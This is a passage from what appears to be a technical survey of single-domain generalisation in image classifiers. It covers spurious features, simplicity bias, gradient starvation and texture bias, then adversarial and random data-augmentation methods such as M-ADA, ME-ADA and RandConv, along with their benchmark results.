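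The spurious weight stays near this value while the core weight grows slowly, in proportion to $\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. The spurious share of the score therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$, so halving it means extending training from $t$ to roughly $t^2$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same rate for a wider class of problems without geometric skew, where convergence is slower when the spurious correlation is stronger. In the toy example, the leftover weight does little harm because the target contains only points that also occur in training. With photographs, it could outweigh weak evidence for the core feature, such as a half-hidden cow.

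To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one in which an added spurious feature matched the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the non-matching ones ten to one. Although duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

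An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues suggests that looking only for obvious correlations is not enough. They tinted most of their training images of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal, and tinted all the test images green. The accuracy of a ResNet fell by about 20% or more. They attribute the fall to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

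### Simplicity bias

The features in the two-feature example differed only in scale, but features can also differ in how complicated a rule they require. In the classic experiments on this, reported in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make full use of it. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of all negative ones, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

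The MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit on a photograph. One class combines the digit 0 with a car and the other combines the digit 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, were trained on these combined images and reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones did not change the predictions, while replacing the digits reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photographs alone scored 95.4%, so the photographs were also learnable.

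The preference for simple features can lower accuracy even in the source domain. In a synthetic dataset, Shah and colleagues combined a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy with 49 complex features that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Neither averaging several independently trained networks nor adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to cause mistakes, led to use of the complex features. In a later MNIST-CIFAR experiment, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that longer training did not help either.

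It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. A real photograph has no separate "shape half" that can be swapped for another.

### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, offer a mechanism by which learning one feature stops a network from learning another. The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. For an example with score $m=y f(x)$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor

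$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

which is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when $m=0$ and about 0.007 when $m=5$. If a network quickly learns colour, and colour alone brings most scores up to 5, those examples almost stop changing the weights, including the weights that would respond to shape.

Pezeshki and colleagues study very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their weights. They prove that with two classes and two features that overlap in the training examples, strengthening the dominant feature lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. They illustrate the idea with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can get every answer right by following the arrows, and training then no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though the information is in the book.

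Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat y\|^2$ to the loss, where $\hat y$ contains the model's outputs. This limits how much a quickly learned feature can increase them. On the coloured digits, with the two training domains merged, spectral decoupling reached 68.4% in the test domain, compared with 23.7% for ERM. The model still learned colour, since it scored 9.4% on images with colour but no digit, the same as ERM. But it was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh colour. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the settings on the test domain, which is oracle validation. In addition, about 15% of the training images were counterexamples, so the result does not carry over to a source without any.

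They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, or 1,387 images. Despite these counterexamples, ERM averaged 94.6% accuracy but reached only 40.4% on its worst group. After they tuned four settings, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

### Texture bias and its revision

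The best-known claim about which features networks prefer in ordinary photographs comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) build up their features from small patches of an image. The researchers generated 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify them. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

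The architecture did not make this preference for texture inevitable. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. In the conflicting images, the texture often filled the background as well as the object, and it carried colour and fragments of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

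| Cue removed | How | ResNet-50, basic training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smoothing that keeps edges | 80% | |
| Global shape | Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 83% | |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 28% | 76% |

A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape (small pieces of outline) was removed. The same architecture with older training depended mostly on local shape, so the training recipe made a large difference.

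The comparison is not quite even because, by Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 might have lost more accuracy under stronger smoothing. Still, both studies found that older networks relied heavily on fine local detail, which is likely to change between a photograph and a sketch. Reliance also varied by field, with models for medical images depending more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture.

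### Learning rates and counterexamples

Recent work shows that the learning rate, an ordinary training setting, can strongly affect which features a network picks. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with different learning rates on data in which the core feature predicted the label perfectly but was harder to learn than the spurious one. All the networks in the experiments below reached 100% training accuracy. The researchers then tested them on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

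| Training data | Counterexamples | Network | Lowest test accuracy | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 2.5% | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Two digits side by side | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ten classes | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Higher learning rates generally gave better results, until training became unstable. For a pretrained transformer on the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, a smaller spread than for the ResNets in the table.

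Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect through counterexamples, the training examples on which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. Early in training, the network follows the spurious feature and gets these examples wrong. A large learning rate makes the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in these mistakes, and cross-entropy assigns a high loss to confident mistakes. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are counterexamples with a score of $-1$ and the rest have a score of $+1$. The counterexamples then contribute about 10% of the total loss. If all the outputs become five times as large, they contribute about 95%, and the next training steps mostly correct them. In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the counterexamples' peak share of the loss during training.

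This explanation applies only if the data contain some counterexamples. The original two-class MNIST-CIFAR data contain none, so scaling up the outputs only makes the loss smaller.

### Making a network learn something else

When there are no counterexamples, one option is to train several networks and force each to use different features. The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) does this for the two-class MNIST-CIFAR data. After each round of training, the method uses a singular value decomposition to find the three most important input directions of every weight matrix. It then prevents the next network from using any of the directions collected so far.

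In the early rounds, swapping the digits between classes produced nearly 100% error and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 70%. The method had made a simple network use the photographs without any counterexamples. However, error on ordinary validation images rose, and the procedure does not indicate which round's network relies on the core feature. The data cannot indicate this either, for the reasons given in the previous section.

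The method gave little benefit on larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, then trained a linear classifier on each group's combined features to classify images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The classifier scored 29.8% when the networks differed only in their random starting weights and 30.4% when they were trained with barred directions. Yunis suspects that the later networks found the same features again in rearranged form. Penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations raised the score to 35.7%. This test uses labelled CIFAR-100 images, which SDG forbids for a target domain, so it measures which features are available, not whether a source-trained classifier would use the right ones.

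The gain disappeared in language modelling. Yunis trained models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Ordinary groups of models had a loss of 7.68, and five versions of the similarity penalty gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72. The models had learned to represent text differently but made much the same predictions. Yunis then tried rewarding disagreement between the outputs and giving more weight to words on which earlier models had been wrong or uncertain. These methods gave losses between 7.65 and 7.69, which was no clear improvement on ordinary groups. Yunis suggests that one likely problem is that they cannot distinguish correct differing predictions from incorrect ones.

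### When the simple feature is the core one

A bias towards simple or prominent features is harmful only if those features are spurious. Swapping the scales in the two-feature example, so that the core feature is $3y$ and the spurious one is $y$, gives maximum-margin weights of $(0.3,\,0.1)$. When the spurious sign flips, the score is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so every prediction is still right even though the training data contain no counterexamples.

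Pezeshki and colleagues also concede that if the features a network learns first are sufficient in the target domain, gradient starvation protects it from overfitting by making it ignore the rest. In MNIST-CIFAR, ordinary training would work well for a user who wanted to read the digit, and Yunis's later networks would be worse. Methods that counteract simplicity bias therefore assume that the spurious feature is the simpler one. This is often plausible for a background colour or a hospital's mark on a scan, but only knowledge of the task can justify it.

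### What more data from the same source can fix

Suppose a hospital scans every patient with pneumonia on one machine and every healthy patient on another. Which machine was used then predicts the label perfectly, and even a million more scans collected this way would include no counterexamples. The extra scans could teach the network more about lungs, but training on them would not penalise it for relying on the machine.

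If the hospital breaks this rule for one patient in a thousand, a larger sample does help. A training set of 500 scans has about a 61% chance of containing no counterexamples, whereas one of 10,000 would contain about ten. But the extra scans would not change the proportion of counterexamples, so the statistical skew would remain. The geometric skew might remain too, since the spurious weight depends on the ratio of $\|w_{\min}\|$ to $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, and both grow with the data.

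Collecting more counterexamples would reduce both skews. Copying the existing ones until the groups are the same size would remove only the statistical skew, because copies add no new points and a network can memorise ten scans just as easily when each appears a thousand times.

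## Adversarial changes to the source examples

When a source domain contains no counterexamples, researchers can try to make some. One approach is to change each source image in the direction that most increases the current model's loss, keep the original label and train on the result. Security researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and usually study changes too small to notice, but single-domain generalisation needs changes large enough to stand in for a new domain.

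If a network recognises digits by colour, changing an image to raise the loss as quickly as possible will change the digit's colour. The recoloured digit, with its old label, is a counterexample to the colour rule the network learned. The same procedure changes the digit's shape if the network relies on shape, and the old label may then be wrong.

### The worst case in a ball of distributions

The theory behind this approach is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which *PAPT++* (2026) defines as minimising the worst-case risk over an "ambiguity set" around the source distribution. Volpi and colleagues take the set to be every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the source:

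$$\min_\theta\ \sup\big\{R^P(\theta)\,:\,D(P,P^S)\le\rho\big\},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $R^P(\theta)$ is the average of the loss $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ over examples drawn from $P$. The set is a ball with radius $\rho$. The distance $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving the probability in one distribution so that it matches the other. It gives sensible answers even when the two distributions have no images in common, as with two different scanners.

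The cost of moving an example $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ is

$$c_\theta=\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2\ \text{ if } y=y',\qquad c_\theta=\infty\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $g(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. Volpi and colleagues measure distance between these features because pixels are a poor guide to meaning. Colouring a greyscale digit changes many pixels but leaves the digit the same. In their experiments, distances between features led to better accuracy on unseen domains than distances between pixels.

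### From the ball to a training loop

Searching every distribution in the ball is intractable. Volpi and colleagues therefore adapt a procedure from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, which replaces the fixed radius with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance. This is a Lagrangian relaxation, and it splits the problem into a separate search for each example:

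$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\gamma D(P,P^S)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P^S}[\phi_\gamma],\qquad \phi_\gamma(x_0,y_0)=\sup_x\big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\gamma\,c_\theta(x,x_0)\big\}.$$

A higher price corresponds to a smaller ball. The label stays at $y_0$ because changing it would cost an infinite amount.

A rough calculation shows what the search does. Let $v$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Moving the features by a small step $\Delta$ gains about $v\cdot\Delta-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, which is largest when $\Delta=v/\gamma$. Substituting this back gives

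$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v\|^2 .$$

With two classes and cross-entropy loss, $v=(1-p_y)(w_{\text{other}}-w_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the right label and the $w$'s are the classifier's weights for each class. The features therefore move towards the other class, along directions the classifier already uses. They move very little if the model is confident in the right label.

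In practice, Volpi and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Train the network for 100 steps on the current dataset.
2. Draw as many images from the dataset as the source originally had, and alter each one with 15 steps of gradient ascent on $\ell-\gamma c_\theta$.
3. Add the altered images to the dataset with their old labels.

After $K$ rounds, training continues on the enlarged dataset. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered, so an image can drift further than a single round would allow.

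On Digits, with $K=4$ and $\gamma=1$, accuracy rose from ERM's 28.3% to 33.5% on SVHN, from 54.8% to 58.4% on MNIST-M and from 40.6% to 44.1% on SYN. It fell from 78.9% to 76.8% on USPS. Volpi and colleagues attribute the fall to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, since training for the worst case helps little when the target is so close to the source.

The penalty weight $\gamma$ had little effect. With $K=4$, values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$ gave accuracies between 30.4% and 34.6% on SVHN, with no clear trend. This is convenient because $\gamma$ can't be tuned without target data, but it also suggests that the nominal size of the ball did not determine the results. Volpi and colleagues also trained seven models with different values of $\gamma$ and used the most confident one for each test image, which raised accuracy on several targets.

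### M-ADA: pushing the images further out

Qiao and colleagues argue that the distance penalty keeps the altered images too close to the source. Their method, M-ADA, adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on source images reconstructs them better than unfamiliar images, so its error indicates how far an image has moved from the source. M-ADA uses a Wasserstein autoencoder, which also makes the compressed codes follow a chosen distribution.

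M-ADA alters an image $x$ into $x^+$ by gradient ascent on

$$\ell(\theta;(x^+,y))\;-\;\alpha\cdot\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x^+)\|^2\;+\;\beta\,\|x^+-V(x^+)\|^2,$$

where $V$ is the autoencoder. The second term keeps the features close to the original, while the third rewards images that $V$ cannot reconstruct. In terms of distributions, the ball becomes a region that is at most a certain distance away in features and at least a certain distance away in pixels. Adding the autoencoder term more than doubled the measured distance between the source and the altered images, from 0.032 to 0.078.

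Each of the $K$ rounds works as follows:

1. Generate a new pseudo-domain $S_k^+$ from the source and the earlier pseudo-domains, with the autoencoder frozen.
2. Retrain the autoencoder on $S_k^+$, so that the next round has to move somewhere new.
3. Take a trial training step on the source, $\hat\theta=\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta;S)$, where $L$ is the classification loss and $\eta$ the learning rate.
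4. Measure the loss of the trial weights $\hat\theta$ on every pseudo-domain so far.
5. Update the real weights to reduce the source loss and these trial losses together:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\Big[L(\theta;S)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(\hat\theta;S_i^+)\Big].$$

The last three steps are a form of meta-learning, in which training optimises the result of a learning step. To first order, $L(\hat\theta;S^+)\approx L(\theta;S^+)-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta;S)\cdot\nabla L(\theta;S^+)$. The update therefore favours weights at which a step that reduces the loss on the source also reduces it on the pseudo-domains.

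On Digits, M-ADA averaged 59.5%, against 49.3% for ERM and 54.6% for the method of Volpi and colleagues. Removing the autoencoder term, which moves the images further, lowered M-ADA's score to 55.4%, while removing the meta-learning lowered it to 58.6%. The autoencoder term therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the earlier method.

### Searching for uncertainty

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, make a smaller change to the original loop. Their method, ME-ADA, adds the entropy of the model's prediction, $h(x)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, to the quantity that gradient ascent increases:

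$$\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\beta\,h(x)-\gamma\,c_\theta .$$

Entropy is highest when the model gives every class the same probability. With two classes and $\beta=10$, the value used for the digits, and ignoring distance, an altered image whose true class gets a probability of 0.01 scores $4.6+0.6=5.2$, while one whose true class gets 0.5 scores $0.7+6.9=7.6$. The search therefore selects images with nearly equal class probabilities over most of those the model confidently misclassifies.

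Zhao and colleagues derive the entropy term from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should discard information not needed for the prediction. They look for images that the model compresses badly. The experiments support the term better than the derivation does, because the derivation treats the prediction as a fixed function of the image. Under that assumption, the prediction's entropy for a given image would be zero, but the method increases that entropy.

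Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, extend M-ADA by replacing the autoencoder with a small network that learns how much noise to add to the features. The network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the method adds a random draw from this distribution to the features at several layers. The same mean and spread also control how much the method softens the label by blending it with a smoothed version that gives some probability to every other class. The change cut training time on Digits from 23.7 to 16.4 minutes.

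The next table compares these methods on Digits. The last column gives the ERM average from the same experiments. The results in the first row come from the run by Qiao and colleagues.

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average | ERM average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial augmentation | 35.5% | 60.4% | 45.3% | 77.3% | 54.6% | 49.3% |
| ME-ADA | 42.0% | 64.0% | 49.8% | 79.1% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
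| M-ADA | 42.6% | 67.9% | 49.0% | 78.5% | 59.5% | 49.3% |
| M-ADA with learned noise and soft labels | 43.3% | 67.4% | 57.1% | 77.4% | 61.3% | 49.3% |

The averages for ME-ADA and M-ADA are less than a point apart, but their ERM baselines differ by 3.6 points, so the averages do not show which method is better. The 2021 extension's whole advantage over M-ADA comes from SYN, and it did slightly worse than M-ADA on the other three targets combined.

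### Which changes the altered images cover

CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 photographs altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity. Qiao and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 19 corruptions. At the mildest level, M-ADA scored 90.5% and ERM 87.8%. The gap was much larger at the most severe level, where M-ADA scored 65.6%, ERM 56.1% and the method of Volpi and colleagues 58.3%.

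The gains varied widely with the type of corruption. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 29.0% with ERM to 56.9% with M-ADA, but when the contrast was changed, it fell from 36.9% to 29.7%.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern using 15 corruptions, all five severities and four architectures. Average accuracy was 71.0% for ERM, 75.1% for the original method and 80.5% for ME-ADA. These figures are not comparable with M-ADA's, which are for the most severe level alone. With one architecture, accuracy rose by about 25 points on glass blur and three kinds of noise, but fell slightly on fog, brightness and contrast. Zhao and colleagues note that the gains are mostly in high frequencies (fine detail). This is probably because gradient ascent can change each pixel separately, so its results resemble noise more than a change in lighting.

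### Distance against labels

A small change to an image probably preserves its class but covers only small shifts. Covering larger shifts requires larger changes, after which the image may no longer show the same thing. Assigning an infinite cost to changing a label does not guarantee that the label still fits, because nobody relabels the altered images. Peng and colleagues assume that the label stays the same if the steps are small enough, but warn that too many rounds may break this assumption. In their experiments, as in those of Qiao and colleagues, accuracy peaked at three rounds and then fell.

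The two-feature example from the previous section illustrates the conflict numerically. An example with label $+1$ has the core feature $x_1=1$ and the spurious feature $x_2=3$, and in the target domain $x_2$ becomes $-3$.

| Change to the example at $(1,3)$ | New position | Distance | Distance if $x_2$ counts a tenth | Is the old label still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature flips | $(1,-3)$ | 6 | 0.6 | Yes |
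| Core feature flips | $(-1,3)$ | 2 | 2 | No |

A ball large enough to include the target also includes the example whose label is wrong. A smaller ball can favour the wrong classifier. The rule that uses only the core feature fails once an example moves by more than 1, whereas the maximum-margin rule with weights $(0.1,\,0.3)$ withstands changes of up to about 3.2. Training against changes of size 1.5 would therefore favour the maximum-margin rule, which gets every target example wrong.

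If changes in $x_2$ count only a tenth as much towards the distance, a ball of radius 1 includes the first change and excludes the second, so the conflict disappears. But choosing that distance requires knowing which feature is spurious. Learned features do not provide this knowledge, because nothing in source training makes a network represent a change in a spurious feature as small.

In the digit experiments, it seems to have been only a minor problem that adversarial changes could make an image lose its class. When Qiao and colleagues removed the term that keeps features close to the original, M-ADA's average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Peng and colleagues found that most of their learned changes to MNIST images fell on the background, where they do not affect the digit. Their soft labels offer some protection if an image does lose its class, but smoothing spreads the remaining probability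 equally over the other digits, so a 3 that now looks like an 8 is given no more probability of being an 8 than of being any other wrong digit.

### What the robustness guarantee covers

Qiao and colleagues describe learning from these altered domains "with theoretical guarantees". The relaxed problem does imply a bound for any target distribution $P^T$:

$$R^T(\theta)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P^S}[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\,D(P^T,P^S).$$

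If the first term is 0.3 and $\gamma=1$, a target at distance 0.1 has a loss of at most 0.4. For a target at distance 5 the bound is 5.3, which is useless because guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Moving an example to another label adds an infinite amount to the distance, so the distance is infinite whenever the classes occur in different proportions. For example, a hospital where pneumonia is more common is infinitely far from the source, even if it uses the same scanner.

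The first term is also hard to compute, because it requires finding the worst possible change to each image. Sinha and colleagues prove "moderate levels of robustness" for smooth losses, and their experiments use imperceptible changes. With larger changes and deep networks, gradient ascent may stop at a change that is not the worst, and Volpi and colleagues call their loop a heuristic.

A new drawing style or scanner may fall outside the ball because it changes all parts of the image together. Inverting a black-and-white image of 32 × 32 pixels changes all 1,024 pixels and moves the image a Euclidean distance of 32. Turning a 3 into an 8 might change only 30 pixels, a distance of about 5.5. Ideal features would be identical for a digit and its inverted copy, but training only on white digits against black does not teach a network to give the two similar features. The fall in accuracy on changed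 contrast suggests that the same problem could arise with a scanner that renders tissue lighter or darker.

Results on style changes fit this account. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares methods trained on DomainNet's real photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone. ERM averaged 23.8% on the other five domains, the original adversarial method 24.3% and ME-ADA 24.6%. RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image edits, reached 26.3% without adversarial search.

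*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* also argues that adversarial methods, even with a normalisation layer designed for them, cannot cover an arbitrary style far from the source. One response is to search the outputs of an image generator instead of pixels, as *PAPT++* does.

### Controlling the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues build on AdvST. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* explains that AdvST treats standard augmentations as transformations with learnable settings. The adversarial search adjusts these settings, such as the strength of a colour change, and the settings determine the pixels. An image can then change a lot without turning into noise, provided that the chosen transformations preserve its class.

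Their own contribution concerns how the network learns from the altered images. They argue that adversarial training explores too little of the space of possible weights, and they control this exploration with the Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how quickly two nearby paths separate. If two copies of a network differ by a small amount $\delta_t$ in their weights, then after one step of gradient descent

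$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t,\qquad \mathrm{LE}=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\ln\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A positive exponent means that the copies drift apart and training is unstable. A strongly negative one means that they quickly converge. Zhang and colleagues aim for a value just below zero, which they call the edge of chaos. Whenever the exponent rises by $\Delta\mathrm{LE}$, they multiply the learning rate by $e^{-\beta\Delta\mathrm{LE}}$, and otherwise they leave it alone.

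| Benchmark | ERM | AdvST | AdvST with the Lyapunov rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 57.8% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| Office-Home | 43.6% | 52.6% | 54.4% |
| DomainNet | 23.8% | 27.2% | 28.2% |

With only 10% of the source data, the rule raised AdvST's average on PACS from 49.3% to 58.7%. It also improved the older methods. The original adversarial method gained 0.5 points on PACS and 5.2 on Office-Home, and ME-ADA gained 2.3 and 7.0 respectively.

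The rule can only lower the learning rate, and a lower rate by itself tends to bring a negative exponent closer to zero. If $\eta H=0.1$ in some direction, for example, the exponent there is $\ln 0.9\approx-0.105$, and halving the rate moves it to $\ln 0.95\approx-0.051$. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary learning-rate decay. The rule also does not widen the range of shifts that the altered images cover, which still depends on AdvST's transformations.

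### A memory of altered features

Yan, Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory*, alter features instead of images and keep the results in a memory bank, which the model consults during training and testing. After a warm-up period, they group the source features into clusters and fill the bank with a sample from every cluster. The bank is a tenth of the size of the training set. To update it, they move source features by gradient ascent with random noise:

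$$z^{t+1}=z^t+\eta_t\nabla_z\ell+\sqrt{2\eta_t}\,\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise and the step size $\eta_t$ shrinks over time. Each update replaces 70% of the bank, starting with the features that the classifier is most certain about.

For a new image with features $z$, an attention mechanism compares $z$ with every stored feature $z_i$ and assigns weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to 1. The classifier receives both $z$ and the weighted average $z^a=\sum_i\alpha_iz_i$. During training, the target label is half the image's own label and half the weighted average of the stored labels. However unusual a test image is, $z^a$ lies among features similar to those the classifier has trained on. It may still resemble the wrong class if the attention mechanism gives high weights to the wrong features.

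On Digits this method averaged 80.5%, far above the earlier adversarial methods. The adversarial step accounts for only a small part of the improvement:

| Version | Digits average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.5% |
| Without adversarial changes to the stored features | 77.7% |
| Without the memory at test time | 76.3% |
| With $z^a$ replacing $z$ instead of accompanying it | 60.8% |
| Without training on the memory features | 51.7% |

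The 80.5% is also the highest accuracy Yan and colleagues got when they tested different settings on this benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.5% when they changed only the share of the bank replaced at each update. A user without target data could not choose the best value this way.

On PACS with photographs as the source, the method averaged 59.9%, against 59.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On DomainNet it reached 28.7%. It is difficult to compare with AdvST and the Lyapunov rule because results for the same older method vary widely between papers. Yan and colleagues list an average of 37.8% for the original adversarial method trained on PACS photographs with a ResNet-18, while Zhang and colleagues list 52.4% in their main comparison and 40.7% in a later table.

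## Random and hand-designed transformations

Adversarial methods use the current model's gradients to search for each change to an image. A simpler option is to pick a type of change in advance, such as recolouring, and apply it at random. Random changes take little computing time, and on Digits several of them have given higher accuracy than the early adversarial methods.

### Making a feature uninformative

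Take the source domain of coloured digits in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape agrees 75% of the time. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each training image and recolours it red or green accordingly. If $C'$ is the new colour and $S$ the shape, then

$$P(Y\mid C')=P(Y)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(Y\mid S,C')=P(Y\mid S).$$

The new colour carries no information about the label, so the most accurate rule on the altered data uses shape. About half of the altered images are counterexamples, even if the source had none.

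Some training images can keep their original colour. If a share $q$ of the images gets a random colour, colour agrees with the label for a share $0.9(1-q)+0.5q=0.9-0.4q$ of the images. This falls below the 75% agreement for shape once $q$ exceeds 0.375. With half of the images recoloured, colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, and the best rule follows shape whenever the two disagree.

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) trained a network on the coloured digits with random changes of hue and position. The network reached 74.1% accuracy in the test domain, well above both ERM and IRM and close to the 75% that a perfect shape rule would score.

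Ilse and colleagues describe augmentation as a simulated experiment. Let an image be $x=f(h_s,h_c)$, where $h_s$ stands for the spurious features and $h_c$ for the core ones. A real experiment would change $h_s$ before anyone took the picture, for instance by moving a cow to a desert. An augmentation has the same effect if

$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_s,h_c)\big)=f(h_s',h_c),$$

where $h_s'$ is a random new value. Shifting the hue of a finished digit meets this condition, because the result is the same as if the digit had had another colour from the start. Editing the desert into a photograph of a cow is harder, since the edit must leave the cow alone.

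### The designer's choice

The condition refers to core and spurious features, so whoever designs the augmentation has already decided which are which. In some versions of the coloured digits in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), colour is the stable feature, so random recolouring would be the wrong choice.

Nor is it safe to apply every available transformation. Ilse and colleagues compared a selection from ten standard edits, including changes of brightness and hue, rotations and flips, with all ten at once:

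| Dataset | No augmentation | All ten edits | Selected edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 70.5% | 95.9% |
| Coloured digits | 17.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 58.8% | 74.9% |

On two of the three datasets, applying all the transformations together was worse than applying none. Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy core features. Random rotation reduced performance on PACS even on its own, probably because animals and people in pictures are usually upright. A transformation can therefore remove useful information even when it preserves the label, as when a picture of a horse is rotated.

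One method for selecting image edits trains a classifier to predict which domain an image came from, then picks the edits that make this prediction hardest. It needs at least two labelled domains, so a designer with only one source domain has to choose edits using knowledge of the task.

A transformation can help even if it doesn't randomise exactly the spurious features. In a synthetic regression problem with five core and five spurious features, Ilse and colleagues added strong noise to various subsets of the features during training. A model trained with noise on all five spurious features performed as well as one that saw only the core features. Adding noise to some core features as well as spurious ones still beat ordinary training in some cases, provided that the noise covered at least three spurious features.

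### Random convolutions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, assume that local texture and colour are spurious and that larger shapes are core. Their method, RandConv, passes each image through a random filter:

1. Draw a filter size $k$ from 1, 3, 5 and 7.
2. Draw the filter's weights $\Theta$ from $N(0,\frac{1}{3k^2})$. The filter turns each patch of $k\times k$ pixels, with three colour channels, into one new pixel with three channels. This variance keeps the overall range of pixel values about the same.
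3. Slide the filter over the image $I$ to get $I*\Theta$.
4. In one version of the method, train on $I*\Theta$ half of the time and on the original otherwise. In the other, train on the mixture $\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(I*\Theta)$, with $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
5. Make three such versions of each image and penalise differences between the model's predictions for them.

The penalty in the last step is a consistency loss,

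$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y^{\,j}\,\|\,\bar y\big),$$

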